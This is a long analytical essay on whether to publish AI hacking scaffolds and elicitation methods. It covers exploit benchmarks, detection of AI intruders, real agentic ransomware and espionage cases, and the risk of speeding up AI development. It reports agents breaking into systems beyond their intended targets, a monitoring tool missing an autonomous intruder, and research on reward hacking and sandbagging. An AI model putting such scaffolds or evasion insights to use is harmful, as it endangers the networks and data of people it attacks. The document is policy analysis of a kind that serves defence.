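Mozilla's first prompts resembled ones that others had already described publicly, but they were so simple that its engineers might have written them anyway. It is also hard to tell how much Mozilla gained by running the search itself instead of waiting for reports, because it switched from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview along the way, and the better model may account for much of the increase.

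Other defenders have published their methods. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (Jones, 2026) explains how the internet company Cloudflare searches for flaws in several stages and uses an adversarial review to remove false reports. *How we found 24 Android vulnerabilities* (Stubbings, 2026) describes an open-source agent built at the code-hosting company GitHub and shows readers how to run it on their own apps. In a general guide for developers, OpenSSF (2026), a foundation for open-source security, recommends that one step look for flaws and a separate step check them, because an agent that does both at once often dismisses real ones. But it also notes that a short prompt with a hint about where to look can work surprisingly well.

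By late 2026 many maintainers had more reports than they could deal with. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) counts more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had been able to review about 6,000. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites Garrity's count of 217 flaws fixed in Project Glasswing's first seven months, out of thousands reported. That is fewer than the 271 Mozilla alone announced, perhaps because Mozilla lists many bugs under one CVE entry. The true total is probably higher, but it would still be small compared with the number of reports.

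Models don't yet clear this backlog by writing patches. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading mid-2026 models to repair six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every known route of attack without breaking something else. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place.

A maintainer with a backlog gains little from a better way of finding flaws, whereas an attacker may need only one flaw and doesn't have to fix it. Maintainers would gain more from methods for removing duplicate reports, ranking the rest and checking patches. These methods are also safer to publish. For example, the testing framework that Mierczuk and colleagues released for AI-written patches is of little use to someone trying to break into a network.

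Maintainers can also benefit without learning the method. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes how GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports and sent them privately to six open-source projects. Anthropic's scanning service gives participating projects the results of free, regular scans. Neither approach helps a company that won't show its private code to outsiders, so that company has to run the search itself.

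### Detecting an AI intruder

There is little evidence about detection. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff gave several models an ordinary researcher's access to a test copy of the institute's research platform and let them attack it. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in model costs, and AISI then closed the route. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to assume other credentials.

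AISI built the autonomous agent with Inspect, its free testing framework, so other organisations can run similar exercises. To find gaps in their monitoring, they need an agent that behaves like a real intruder, but it does not have to be the best available.

Publishing a scaffold probably helps detection less than publishing an attack tool does. Litvak could recognise tools by patterns in their compiled code, but a scaffold can stay on the attacker's computer, so the victim sees only the commands it sends. A developer that hosts the model could search for the scaffold's published prompts, at least until attackers reworded them.

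### Raising the alarm without the method

The results of an elicitation experiment can alert people even if the method stays secret. Mozilla started building its harness after fixing flaws that Anthropic had reported to it privately. When Carlini and colleagues announced Mythos Preview's abilities, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed, so they withheld most of the details. For some flaws, they published a hash, a short string computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document, but once Anthropic releases it, anyone can check that it is the same document Anthropic had in April.

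A researcher could publish a model's score and a hash of the scaffold. The hash would show that the scaffold existed, but not that it worked, so an outside evaluator would have to run the scaffold to confirm the score.

Even an announcement without details can help attackers. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes two cases from July. In one, researchers mentioned a serious flaw in Fastjson, a widely used software component, and other people had working exploits before the researchers released the full details. In the other, people reconstructed a WordPress flaw before its finders had published their research. News that a scaffold greatly improves a model's hacking could similarly prompt others to look for it, and a simple scaffold would not take long to rediscover.

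### Who needs the full method

Developers and government institutes can exchange a dangerous scaffold privately because they are few and already work together. A university team, a new evaluation company or the maintainer of a small program may not belong to any such group. Proposed tiered-access schemes would admit some of them after vetting, but whoever decides on admission may overlook someone who would have had the next useful idea.

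Publication helps these outsiders most when the method improves the test itself, as the advice on budgets, the hidden-ability models and the patch-checking tools do. It is harder to justify for a scaffold that mainly makes a model better at breaking into systems, since evaluators can share the scaffold without publishing it and owners can still receive the flaws it finds. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also argued for sharing because of its effects on AI development, which a comparison of attackers and defenders leaves out.

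## What attackers gain from published elicitation methods

An attacker without access to Claude Mythos Preview can download an open-weight model and try to elicit better performance from it. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) measured how much better that performance can get. They asked two open-weight models to write a working exploit for each flaw in ExploitBench, a set of 41 known and patched flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine.

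ExploitBench counts 16 stages of progress on each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses. Kang and colleagues gave each model three runs per flaw and scored the share of stages it reached in at least one run. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean half the exploits worked.

### Agents that stop too soon

Each run could last up to 2,000 turns (model replies), but the models rarely used them all. MiMo-V2.6-Pro ended 93% of its runs early by replying without taking further action, for example with a message that the rest was impossible.

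Kang and colleagues first let the models stop on their own. They then had the scaffold prompt stalled models to continue, and had the models summarise their work whenever the record grew too long. Finally, they added their own method, which manages the summaries so that an early wrong conclusion is less likely to end the search. The table gives the scores on 21 of the flaws, all of which Mythos Preview had fully exploited in earlier tests.

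| Model | Turn limit | Stops by itself | Told to continue | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2,000 | 25.3% | 49.1% | 51.8% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 2,000 | 32.4% | 53.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 300 | – | 58.6% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 300 | – | 91.1% | – |

MiMo beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the new method, but it had more than six times as many turns, and GPT-5.5 might also have improved with 2,000 turns. The method can still help an attacker even though the comparison was unequal. MiMo fully exploited five of the 21 flaws with it, and none when the model stopped by itself. A run with the new method cost about $15 on average.

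Most of the improvement came from telling a stalled agent to carry on, which an attacker would probably think of without the paper. This accounted for 20.9 of the 34.6 points MiMo gained and 23.8 of DeepSeek's 26.5. The paper's new method added the other 13.7 points for MiMo and 2.7 for DeepSeek, and these smaller numbers are the better estimate of what attackers gain from the publication.

Even so, MiMo started 58.7 points behind Mythos Preview and finished 24.1 behind. A public method can therefore partly make up for not having access to a restricted model, at least for an attacker with time to spare. It may help less on harder flaws. On the 20 flaws that Mythos Preview had not fully exploited, telling DeepSeek to continue added about half as many stages as it did on the other 21.

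Test scores can also make closed models look more useful to attackers than they are. In July 2026, AISI and a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. TechInformed reported that K3 fully exploited none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the strongest models in the comparison averaged 20. But the testers had switched off the American closed models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An attacker can therefore use all of K3's measured ability, but perhaps much less of a closed model's. K3 may also be capable of more than its score of zero suggests, because MiMo too produced no full exploits until somebody made it continue.

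Kang and colleagues have promised to release their code but are keeping the exploits private. The exploits will lose their value sooner than the code, because they all target flaws that already have patches, while the code might also work on unpatched flaws and with future models.

### How scaffolds age

Some scaffolds have become much more powerful since they were written. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) report in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that the success rate of Cochise, a hacking agent two of them built, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with the models released around November 2025. Anyone with an old copy of such a tool can connect it to a newer model, whereas an old Metasploit module works on fewer machines each month.

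A better model improves other scaffolds too, so the factor of 16 to 25 doesn't measure what Cochise gives an attacker. In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) themselves attribute the tool's attacking ability to the models. Cochise has only 630 lines of code, and the comparable tools they examined have 3 to 15 times as many. With either Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Opus 4.7, it took over an entire simulated company network in three of five runs. The Gemini runs cost $1.75 an hour.

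Measuring what Cochise adds requires running the same model in a different scaffold. Happe and Cito briefly tried this with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal programming agent, which managed the first break-in on the same network but did not get much further. Cochise evidently helped, but they warn that they tested only one model at one point in time, and they expect tasks to need less scaffolding as models improve.

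Programming agents already show signs of this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares scaffolds on software problems. Depending on the scaffold, success ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 73.2% to 77.6% with the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The earlier range covers six scaffolds and the later one three, so the choice of scaffolds may explain some of the narrowing, but probably not a fall from 20 points to about four.

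Specialist hacking scaffolds can also do worse than simple ones. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a minimal agent and six scaffolds that other researchers had designed for hacking, using four open models and three sets of exercises. The specialist scaffold did worse than the minimal agent in 15 of the 32 comparisons where each had four attempts, so withholding one of these scaffolds would often have protected nobody.

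Happe and Cito note that a structured scaffold still helps smaller models. Attackers may prefer smaller models because they can run them on their own computers, where no AI company can see what they are doing. A scaffold could therefore remain useful to these attackers even if it stopped helping the best models.

### Scaffolds that add more

Fan and colleagues' own system, CyberEvolver, rewrites its scaffold for each target after analyzing its failed attempts. On average, it solved 13.6 percentage points more of the exercises than the minimal agent did in 16 attempts. Further retries had helped the minimal agent little, as it gained only 1.4 points between four attempts and 16. Kim and colleagues' scaffold mostly improved reliability, but CyberEvolver seems to let the same model solve problems that it would not solve with any number of retries.

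Fan and colleagues argue that hacking suits this approach because a program can easily check whether an attack worked. The agent could also fail repeatedly in the exercises without anyone locking it out, whereas on a real network, a company might notice the second or third attempt. The count of 16 attempts leaves out the extra computation CyberEvolver uses to study its failures. Still, a scaffold that adapts itself to each target may stay useful longer than one with fixed instructions, and Fan and colleagues have released CyberEvolver for anyone to use. They tested it with Kimi K2.5 and other models that newer ones have since overtaken, so it is unclear how much the scaffold would add today.

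An attacker who wants a good scaffold may not need one built for hacking. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues tested one mid-range model in five scaffolds on the same 33 Cybench exercises. Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI make for programmers, each solved 15. CAI, a framework built for security work, solved seven. CAI has fixed limits on cost and number of turns, which may explain part of its poor result.

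The scaffolds did not all solve the same exercises. Four of them solved a combined 17 when working separately and 19 when they could share what they found. A researcher who keeps a hacking scaffold private can't keep attackers from having a decent one, because millions of programmers need scaffolds too. At most, the researcher withholds the private scaffold's advantage over Claude Code. In this experiment, the best combination solved four more of the 33 exercises than Claude Code did, and CAI solved fewer than Claude Code.

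Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues deliberately used a mid-range model because they expected a stronger one to solve most of the easier exercises in any scaffold, which would have hidden the differences they wanted to measure. That makes sense for comparing scaffolds, but it means the difference might be smaller for an attacker with a better model.

### How an agent differs from Metasploit

Happe, Cito and Wachter argue that experience with older attack tools is a poor guide to agents, because it is harder to predict what agents will do, what impact they will have and who will use them. A Metasploit module does much the same thing each time, and its developer knows what it does, whereas an agent chooses its own commands, which the scaffold's developer can't list in advance.

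A module's impact is limited because the user picks the target, but an agent pursues a general goal and may reach systems that nobody meant it to attack. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face. An agent can also run an attack tool and interpret its output for users, who used to need some training to do either. The people who gain most from a publication are usually moderately skilled, and a good agent extends that group to less skilled people.

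Happe and colleagues accept that older tools had some of these features. Metasploit, for example, brought exploits to many more people, but its collection of modules was limited and its users still chose their targets. They argue that with older tools, a limit in one area made up for the lack of a limit in another, but agents loosen all these limits at once.

This is persuasive about users and impact. The argument about actions gives less reason to fear attackers, because unpredictable tools hurt them too. A ransomware gang must be able to decrypt the files its program encrypts, or victims will learn not to pay. A spy needs a tool that doesn't reveal the operation. For these users, a predictable module may still be better.

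The unpredictability also affects what a scaffold's author is responsible for. Happe and colleagues imagine an author who adds good safeguards, but a user then connects a later model that gets around them. They doubt it is fair to blame the author for an ability nobody could have foreseen. But an author who publishes a hacking scaffold now, after seeing newer models improve Cochise at least 16-fold, can reasonably expect another such improvement. That counts against publishing by Bejtlich's standard, under which authors are responsible for the harm they can foresee.

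### Attacks with published agents

Happe and colleagues mention two real attacks from the summer of 2026. They describe one of these, JadePuffer, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself, as does Sysdig, the security firm that discovered it. According to Sysdig's account, quoted in Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER*, the agent broke in through Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then moved to the victim's database server and attacked the data there.

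"Entirely" is an overstatement, because a person was still directing the model, and apparently not a skilled one, as Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) points out. The operator had stored no decryption keys and given no bitcoin address for the ransom. TechRadar's *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* reports that the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying, and that Langflow's developers had fixed the flaw in April 2025. JadePuffer suggests that an agent can help an incompetent criminal destroy a company's data, but not collect money for it. This is evidence about agents in general rather than published scaffolds.

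In the other case, Happe and colleagues write that attackers used an open-source harness to hack Thailand's finance ministry autonomously. The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry* identifies the harness as Hermes, a free general-purpose agent from the AI company Nous Research. The attackers let Hermes run commands without asking for approval, and it explored the ministry's network, searched files and looked for ways to gain more control.

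The security firm Hunt.io learned all this from a server that the attackers had left open to the public. It could not tell how they had first entered the network, or whether Hermes did that part. The attackers also had their own malware, stolen passwords and scripts written for this ministry. Hunt.io found no sign that they had taken data out. Hermes clearly did much of the exploring, which is slow work for a person, but the evidence doesn't show that it "hacked autonomously".

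Unit 42 found another attacker using Hermes, with a DeepSeek model, and could compare the agent's work with the attacker's own. The agent looked for widely used products with serious flaws, downloaded public exploits and tried them. It failed against both products it chose because the machines it found were not set up the way the exploits required. Working by hand, the attacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 servers belonging to other organisations.

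Unit 42 still considers the agent's method viable, because the agent would have got in if the targets had been configured less carefully. Unit 42 also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes. That seems high for surveying ten kinds of product and then probing about 40 machines, but the agent probably did save time. Its main effect on the outcome was to expose the attacker. When asked over a messaging app to start a file server, it shared the attacker's whole home directory with the internet, including passwords for AI services and lists of targets.

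The same attacker had also tried American models. OpenAI confirmed to Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that it had closed an account it believed to be the attacker's. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed the attacker towards DeepSeek. Kang and colleagues' results matter most to an attacker like this, who has lost access to one company's models and needs better results from a more permissive one.

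Happe and Cito defend the release of Cochise partly by arguing that criminals usually take ready-made tools instead of building their own. The Hermes attacks fit that description, since both attackers took a popular general agent, not a scaffold from a research paper, and added a few parts of their own. A criminal is therefore unlikely to read Cochise's code and learn from it. But Cochise is now itself a ready-made tool that is small and easy to adapt.

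These cases can't show how many attacks succeed because of published agents. In both Hermes cases, investigators learned what had happened because the attackers left a server open, and attackers who make that mistake are probably less capable than average. A careful group could be doing much better with the same software. The cases also don't show how the attackers would have done with a different agent or without one.

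### Published attacks as training data

Attackers gain partly from publications that have nothing to do with elicitation. If models learn to attack from public security research, as Patrick Fussell argued in the IBM article, a researcher who publishes a new attack technique also makes future models, and everyone's scaffolds built on them, slightly better at attacking.

Moonshot has come close to testing this. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed its new model getting steadily better at writing exploits late in training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises among the tasks the model learned by trial and error. For the open-weight version, it removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the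 company did not want to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot then tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel, Node.js and other software, with three attempts at each flaw. The version trained with the security data exploited 90.5% of them, and the version trained without it exploited 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, exploited 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot's new training methods thus raised the score by 47.7 points without the security data, and adding the data raised it by only another 9.5. Another open model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, so attackers could use it to get some of the skill that Moonshot's version without the data lacks.

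On these numbers, general skill at programming and long tasks matters far more than recent security data. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits. Fussell's worry about training data therefore looks exaggerated, at least for exploits of known flaws. Keeping an article private so the next model can't learn from it will probably make little difference to that model.

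There are reasons not to conclude too much from this. The difference looks larger if one counts failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the flaws. Both versions were built on Kimi K3, and Moonshot removed security data only from later training. K3 had presumably already been trained on a great deal of public writing about attacks, so the experiment shows how a model does without more such data, but can't show how well it would do if it had never seen any. Moonshot also removed exercises along with texts, so we don't know how much of the 9.5-point difference came from anything researchers had published.

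The Decoder suggested the opposite explanation for K3's weakness at exploits. An American official had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the answers of Anthropic's models, which refuse advanced hacking requests. If so, K3 might have copied their general skills but not their hacking skills, because the answers contained few attacks. But K3.1 Pro went from 33.3% to 81.0% on Moonshot's test with the security data removed, so a lack of such data can't have been the main cause of K3's weakness.

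A model can look up a technique it didn't learn in training. The agent that Unit 42 studied searched GitHub for popular proofs of concept and took one project's 258 stars, the site's equivalent of likes, as a sign that the exploit was worth trying. Removing security data from training doesn't prevent this. Sharing the newest techniques privately, as Fussell advises, would keep them out of both the training data and the search results. Keeping them out of search results may matter more, because an agent can find a technique the day it is published, before any new model is trained on it.

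A better scaffold might also let attackers recover the hacking ability that Moonshot removed. Kang and colleagues' method raised MiMo's score by 13.7 points over simple continuation, more than the 9.5 points that K3.1 Pro lost. The tests differ, and DeepSeek gained much less from the same method, so the gain can't simply be subtracted from the loss. But Moonshot chose how much hacking ability to release based on one test with the scaffolds available in October 2026, and it can't take the weights back when somebody publishes a better scaffold.

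## Whether publishing elicitation methods speeds up AI development

Publishing elicitation methods may speed up AI development, a concern that had no counterpart in the debate over Metasploit. The exploit that HD Moore published for Samba did not improve its file sharing. At most, it led Samba's developers to fix a flaw sooner. A published scaffold improves the performance of the model that runs in it, often on ordinary work as well as attacks, and some of that work is AI research. If a scaffold lets a model run more experiments in a day, developers may finish the next model sooner, and that model will do better in every scaffold.

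Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risks, called for better tests of AI agents in 2025. It put AI research first among the abilities to measure, because models that do it well could speed up AI development faster than society can adapt.

Developers can copy a published method. Investors may also spend more on AI because of a published score, even if the method behind the score stays secret.

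### Christiano's argument for sharing

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that publishing more would make powerful AI less dangerous even if it sped up development. He ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, had just withheld the details of its agents from a report on GPT-4 and Claude. The team later became METR, an independent evaluator.

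Christiano wanted people to share test tasks, results, descriptions of what agents do well and badly, and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. He said he would strongly discourage anyone from setting out to build better agents for the sake of safety.

Christiano's main reason for sharing was that people make worse decisions when they underestimate AI. A developer who thinks a model is weak will spend too little on protecting it from theft. Even a careful developer may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond largely to what AI can visibly do. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

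He expected a much smaller effect on speed. Companies were already pushing so hard that they were running short of computing power, money and trained scientists, so a few more enthusiasts would add little. People who work with models every day know roughly what the models can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. He also doubted that ideas such as step-by-step reasoning depended on any one publication. Several people had thought of that idea independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI had discussed it before training the model. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about models' abilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

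Christiano also argued that faster progress in agents might do no harm. An agent such as AutoGPT called a language model repeatedly, and each call handled a small task that a person could understand. The model chose steps that a human would probably approve of, so nobody had to train it towards a measurable target that it could reach by cheating. And if a better scaffold lets a weaker model do a job, people don't need to train a larger model whose workings nobody understands.

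Early progress in agents might also slow AI progress later. Companies were spending billions on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, easy improvements would build up unused, which is called an overhang, and abilities would jump once somebody invested properly. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days.

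Half a day for a whole one sounds like a bad bargain, but he valued the later time more, because researchers could then study dangerous systems directly and governments would be paying attention. Let g be the days given back for each day of acceleration, and v the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net gain, in days at today's value, is

gv − 1

Christiano guessed that g = 0.5 and v = 2 for technical research, which gives a result of zero. He thought v was higher for policy work, which makes the result positive. But if g is 0.2 and v is still 2, each day of acceleration loses 0.6 days. Christiano said he was ambivalent about better agents but tentatively guessed that they were good on balance.

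### The replies

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought this picture of agents was wrong. He argued that dividing a task into parts that people can follow hardly helped the models of 2023, and that AutoGPT did not work. He expected companies to train agents end to end, rewarding a model for finishing long tasks and letting it work out how to do them. He considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop, because such agents would be hard for people to check.

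Another commenter pointed to Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft by writing code and clearly needed its scaffold. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that a company like OpenAI would get the same result mostly by training.

Christiano replied that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference. He gave a 50% chance that dividing up tasks would help about as much as step-by-step reasoning had. He also predicted that agents trained on results would still reason in steps that at least looked human.

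Other commenters questioned the overhang argument because work on agents also teaches people how to build agents, so they can use a stronger model as soon as it arrives. That would make g smaller. One asked what evaluators should do if they happened to find a large improvement. Another worried that developers would compete for the top score on ARC Evals' tests and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. ARC Evals had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task.

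Habryka still thought that sharing information about AI abilities was good overall. Christiano acknowledged that readers could accept that conclusion while rejecting everything he had written about agents.

### Agents in 2026

Habryka's forecast has held up better than Christiano's. Developers now train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Moonshot's new training methods, for example, more than doubled its model's success rate at writing exploits, even without security data. In Brilliantov and colleagues' tests, one long session did better than dividing the work among three that could message each other.

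Reinforcement learning also encourages the cheating that Christiano had hoped agents would avoid. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he discussed reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted. He expected fixes for it to help for the next few generations of models. But he thought no single current approach had more than a 50% chance of controlling a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people).

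People can still read the commands that agents run and the notes they write, but perhaps not all of their reasoning. In *The most important graph in AI right now*, METR's head, Beth Barnes, said that models had been poor at reasoning except in written English, which people can monitor, and that this might soon change. Barnes also told 80,000 Hours that models are harder to evaluate when developers hide their written reasoning, because evaluators can't rule out that a model is deliberately underperforming.

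The overhang has probably shrunk as well, because Claude Code and Codex are major products and their makers have strong reasons to look for the easy improvements themselves. In 2023 Christiano expected g to be lower in areas that already attract heavy investment, and even negative in some.

Later days may also no longer be worth more than present ones. Christiano had wanted to save time for the period when AI would be powerful, and he told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. If he is right, that period has more or less arrived, and later days would not have the extra value needed to make up for those lost now. With g at 0.2 and v at 1, each day of acceleration loses 0.8 days.

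Christiano, who has since joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, now wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he expects better security to take at least months. He was talking about how developers train models, so he was not retracting what he had written about test results and scaffolds. But elicitation can include further training, and a published recipe for training agents would spread the kind of knowledge he wants to contain. One reader summed up the 2023 post as approving of published scaffolds, prompts and "posttraining techniques". Publishing posttraining techniques is now much harder to defend with Christiano's reasons.

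### A survey of 47 people

In September 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to offer grants for better measurements of what language-model agents can do. Ajeya Cotra, who was preparing the programme, expected it to bring powerful AI sooner but thought the benefits outweighed this. She worried about the unilateralist's curse.

The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of many people can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose 20 funders consider a project that would do slight harm. Seventeen judge it correctly, but three overestimate its benefits. One of the three funds it, so the project goes ahead although most funders were against it. The same can happen when 20 teams each have a scaffold they could publish.

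A funder can guard against this by asking what the others think and deferring to the majority. Cotra wrote to 47 senior people who had worked full-time on the most serious risks of AI for several years, and 30 replied. Twenty-five were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, the 25 would still have been a narrow majority. But when Cotra asked for their first instinct, 16 liked the plan and 11 felt torn.

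A critic objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had chosen the 47 people herself and had a lot of influence over grants in their field. The answers were not anonymous, and her email began by saying she wanted to launch the programme. Some people probably hesitated to tell a major funder that her plan was harmful, so the true majority may have been smaller.

The survey also can't show that these people would approve of publishing a powerful scaffold, because Cotra asked them about paying for measurements. Habryka leaned positive but would have objected to a $5 million run that trained models on a large variety of games. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no idea whether the programme would help. He thought that tests might give people a false sense of security, and that nobody had a workable plan for what to do if they found something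 dangerous.

The programme produced useful tests. According to Open Philanthropy, the British and American government institutes used some of the resulting benchmarks to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the companies released them. It is much harder to observe whether the programme also sped up AI development, as Cotra expected.

### What leading developers learn from outsiders

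Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, wrote in 2024 that companies might keep elicitation methods secret for commercial reasons but that sharing them seemed fine for safety. He added that the question did not matter yet, because companies tested for dangerous abilities with basic methods rather than powerful secret ones.

That judgement was about the companies' safety tests, and a company's product team may have a much better scaffold than its safety testers. If the whole company's methods are basic, it has more to learn from a good outside publication, so publishing is more likely to speed up its development.

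The limited evidence suggests that leading developers learn something from outsiders, but not much from published scaffolds. METR once put a lot of work into scaffolds and beat many commercial ones on its own tests, but a participant in a 2025 online discussion pointed out that it had gained little compared with waiting six months for developers to train better models. *METR Updates & Research Directions* reports that a small amount of tailoring made a very big difference, though the effect varied a lot. Both accounts can be right, since a scaffold that greatly helps one model may add little to the next.

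Another participant had the impression that Anthropic had trained its models to work well with the tools in Cursor, another company's code editor. If so, an outside scaffold shaped a leading model, but Anthropic could have learned what it needed from that popular product without a research paper. Developers have also trained step-by-step reasoning into their models since 2023, but according to Christiano, OpenAI didn't need outsiders to suggest it.

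Published scores may have more influence than published methods, because they reach investors. METR's best-known graph shows growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who built one of METR's test tasks, argues that the graph helps cause the progress it records. Its main example is the venture capital firm Sequoia, which cited METR's measurements in January 2026 when it presented the performance of long-running agents as the one exponential curve to bet on. The essay compares the graph to Moore's law, a forecast about computer chips that chipmakers came to treat as a schedule.

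A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Measuring is not enough anymore* correctly noted that METR released the graph in March 2025, so it can't have affected earlier models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It may still have affected later ones. Participants in the forum thread *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?* (2026) argue that public benchmarks give companies a target to race for and a better way to measure their own progress.

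One METR employee, giving a personal view, answered that companies already believe AI could soon improve itself and are working towards it, while the public doesn't know this. The employee argued that if the graph mainly sped companies up, companies would be asking METR how to improve their agents, and business customers would be using the graph to choose models. METR has an interest in this answer, but the argument is persuasive about companies. It is less persuasive about investors, because Sequoia used the graph to argue for investing in agents, though it might have invested just as much without the graph.

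A single published scaffold probably does little to speed up the leading developers, because they have large teams working on the same problem and can train the improvement into their next model. A new training method could help them more, because they could apply it with far more computing power than its inventors had.

### Companies that are catching up

A company that is behind has more to gain from a publication. Suppose the leader trains its model with 100 units of compute and a follower uses 20, and a new method improves a model as much as doubling its training compute would. If the leader already uses the method privately, its model performs as if trained with 200 units, ten times the follower's 20. Publication raises the follower to the equivalent of 40 units and cuts the lead to fivefold, without improving the best model in the world. If neither company knew the method, publication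 raises them to the equivalent of 200 and 40 units, which improves the best model but leaves the lead at fivefold.

These numbers are invented, and real methods rarely help two models equally. For instance, Kang and colleagues' method for keeping an agent working helped MiMo much more than DeepSeek. The developers of both models can read the paper and train future models not to give up so early. Anyone who downloads those models then benefits without needing the scaffold.

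Keeping a method private doesn't cut followers off entirely. They can use the leaders' products and imitate what they see, or train their own models on the products' answers, as Moonshot is accused of doing. But copying a method from a finished product takes work that a paper with code would save. Grover's published code and settings saved similar work for the students who copied GPT-2.

The size of the lead matters because a leading developer may want to slow down. A company with a long lead could spend several months on safety tests before releasing a model, but a company only weeks ahead of a competitor may not dare to. Constantin describes Christiano's fear that if developers paused for safety, an adversary could steal their models or methods and race ahead. If the methods had been published, the adversary wouldn't need to steal them.

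## Delayed and restricted release of elicitation methods

A researcher who has built a better scaffold can delay publishing it, as Project Zero does with the details of a software flaw, or share it only with certain people. Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to make attacks harder.

Coordinated disclosure of a software flaw requires someone to notify, a fix they can make, a deadline, and a way to distribute the fix. For example, Project Zero reported a macOS flaw to Apple in October with a deadline of 28 January 2027, and Apple can patch the flaw and distribute the patch through software updates. Whether an elicitation method meets these requirements depends mostly on which models it works on.

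| | Works on one hosted model | Works on any model | Used on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to notify | The developer | Every developer | The developer, but not the people who hold copies |
| A fix | Block the method or limit access | Each developer can limit access to its own hosted models | None for copies already downloaded |
| A deadline | Keeps the developer from stalling | Hard to set, because developers work at different speeds | No fix to the model to wait for |
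| A way to spread the fix | Immediate, on the developer's own computers | Uneven | None |

### Who can act on a warning

Suppose a researcher finds that a short training run through a company's own customisation service restores a hacking skill the company had suppressed. The company can block such runs. The model exists only on its computers, so the block takes effect for every user at once, with no patch gap. Attackers also can't compare the old and new versions to find out what changed, as they can with a macOS patch. If the company can block the method without disrupting ordinary customers, the problem is easier to handle than most software flaws, and a 90-day disclosure deadline would suit it.

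A method that works on any model is harder to keep secret. Telling a stalled agent to carry on, as Kang and colleagues did, would probably help many models, so the researcher would have to warn many companies, and any of them could leak the method. If each of ten companies independently had a 3% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 26%.

Those companies may also want the method for themselves. A software vendor gains little from a report of a flaw except the chance to fix it, but an AI company can build a better scaffold into its products. Reporting a method privately to one company could therefore speed up its work and give it an advantage over its competitors without informing the public.

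The developer of an open-weight model can change only the next model, so any protection has to come from the owners of the software that the existing model might attack. The researcher could give them the scaffold a few months before publishing it so that they could search their own code. But no single patch would show when it was time to publish, and many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had a similar weakness, because nobody could say what had to happen before the full model was safe to release.

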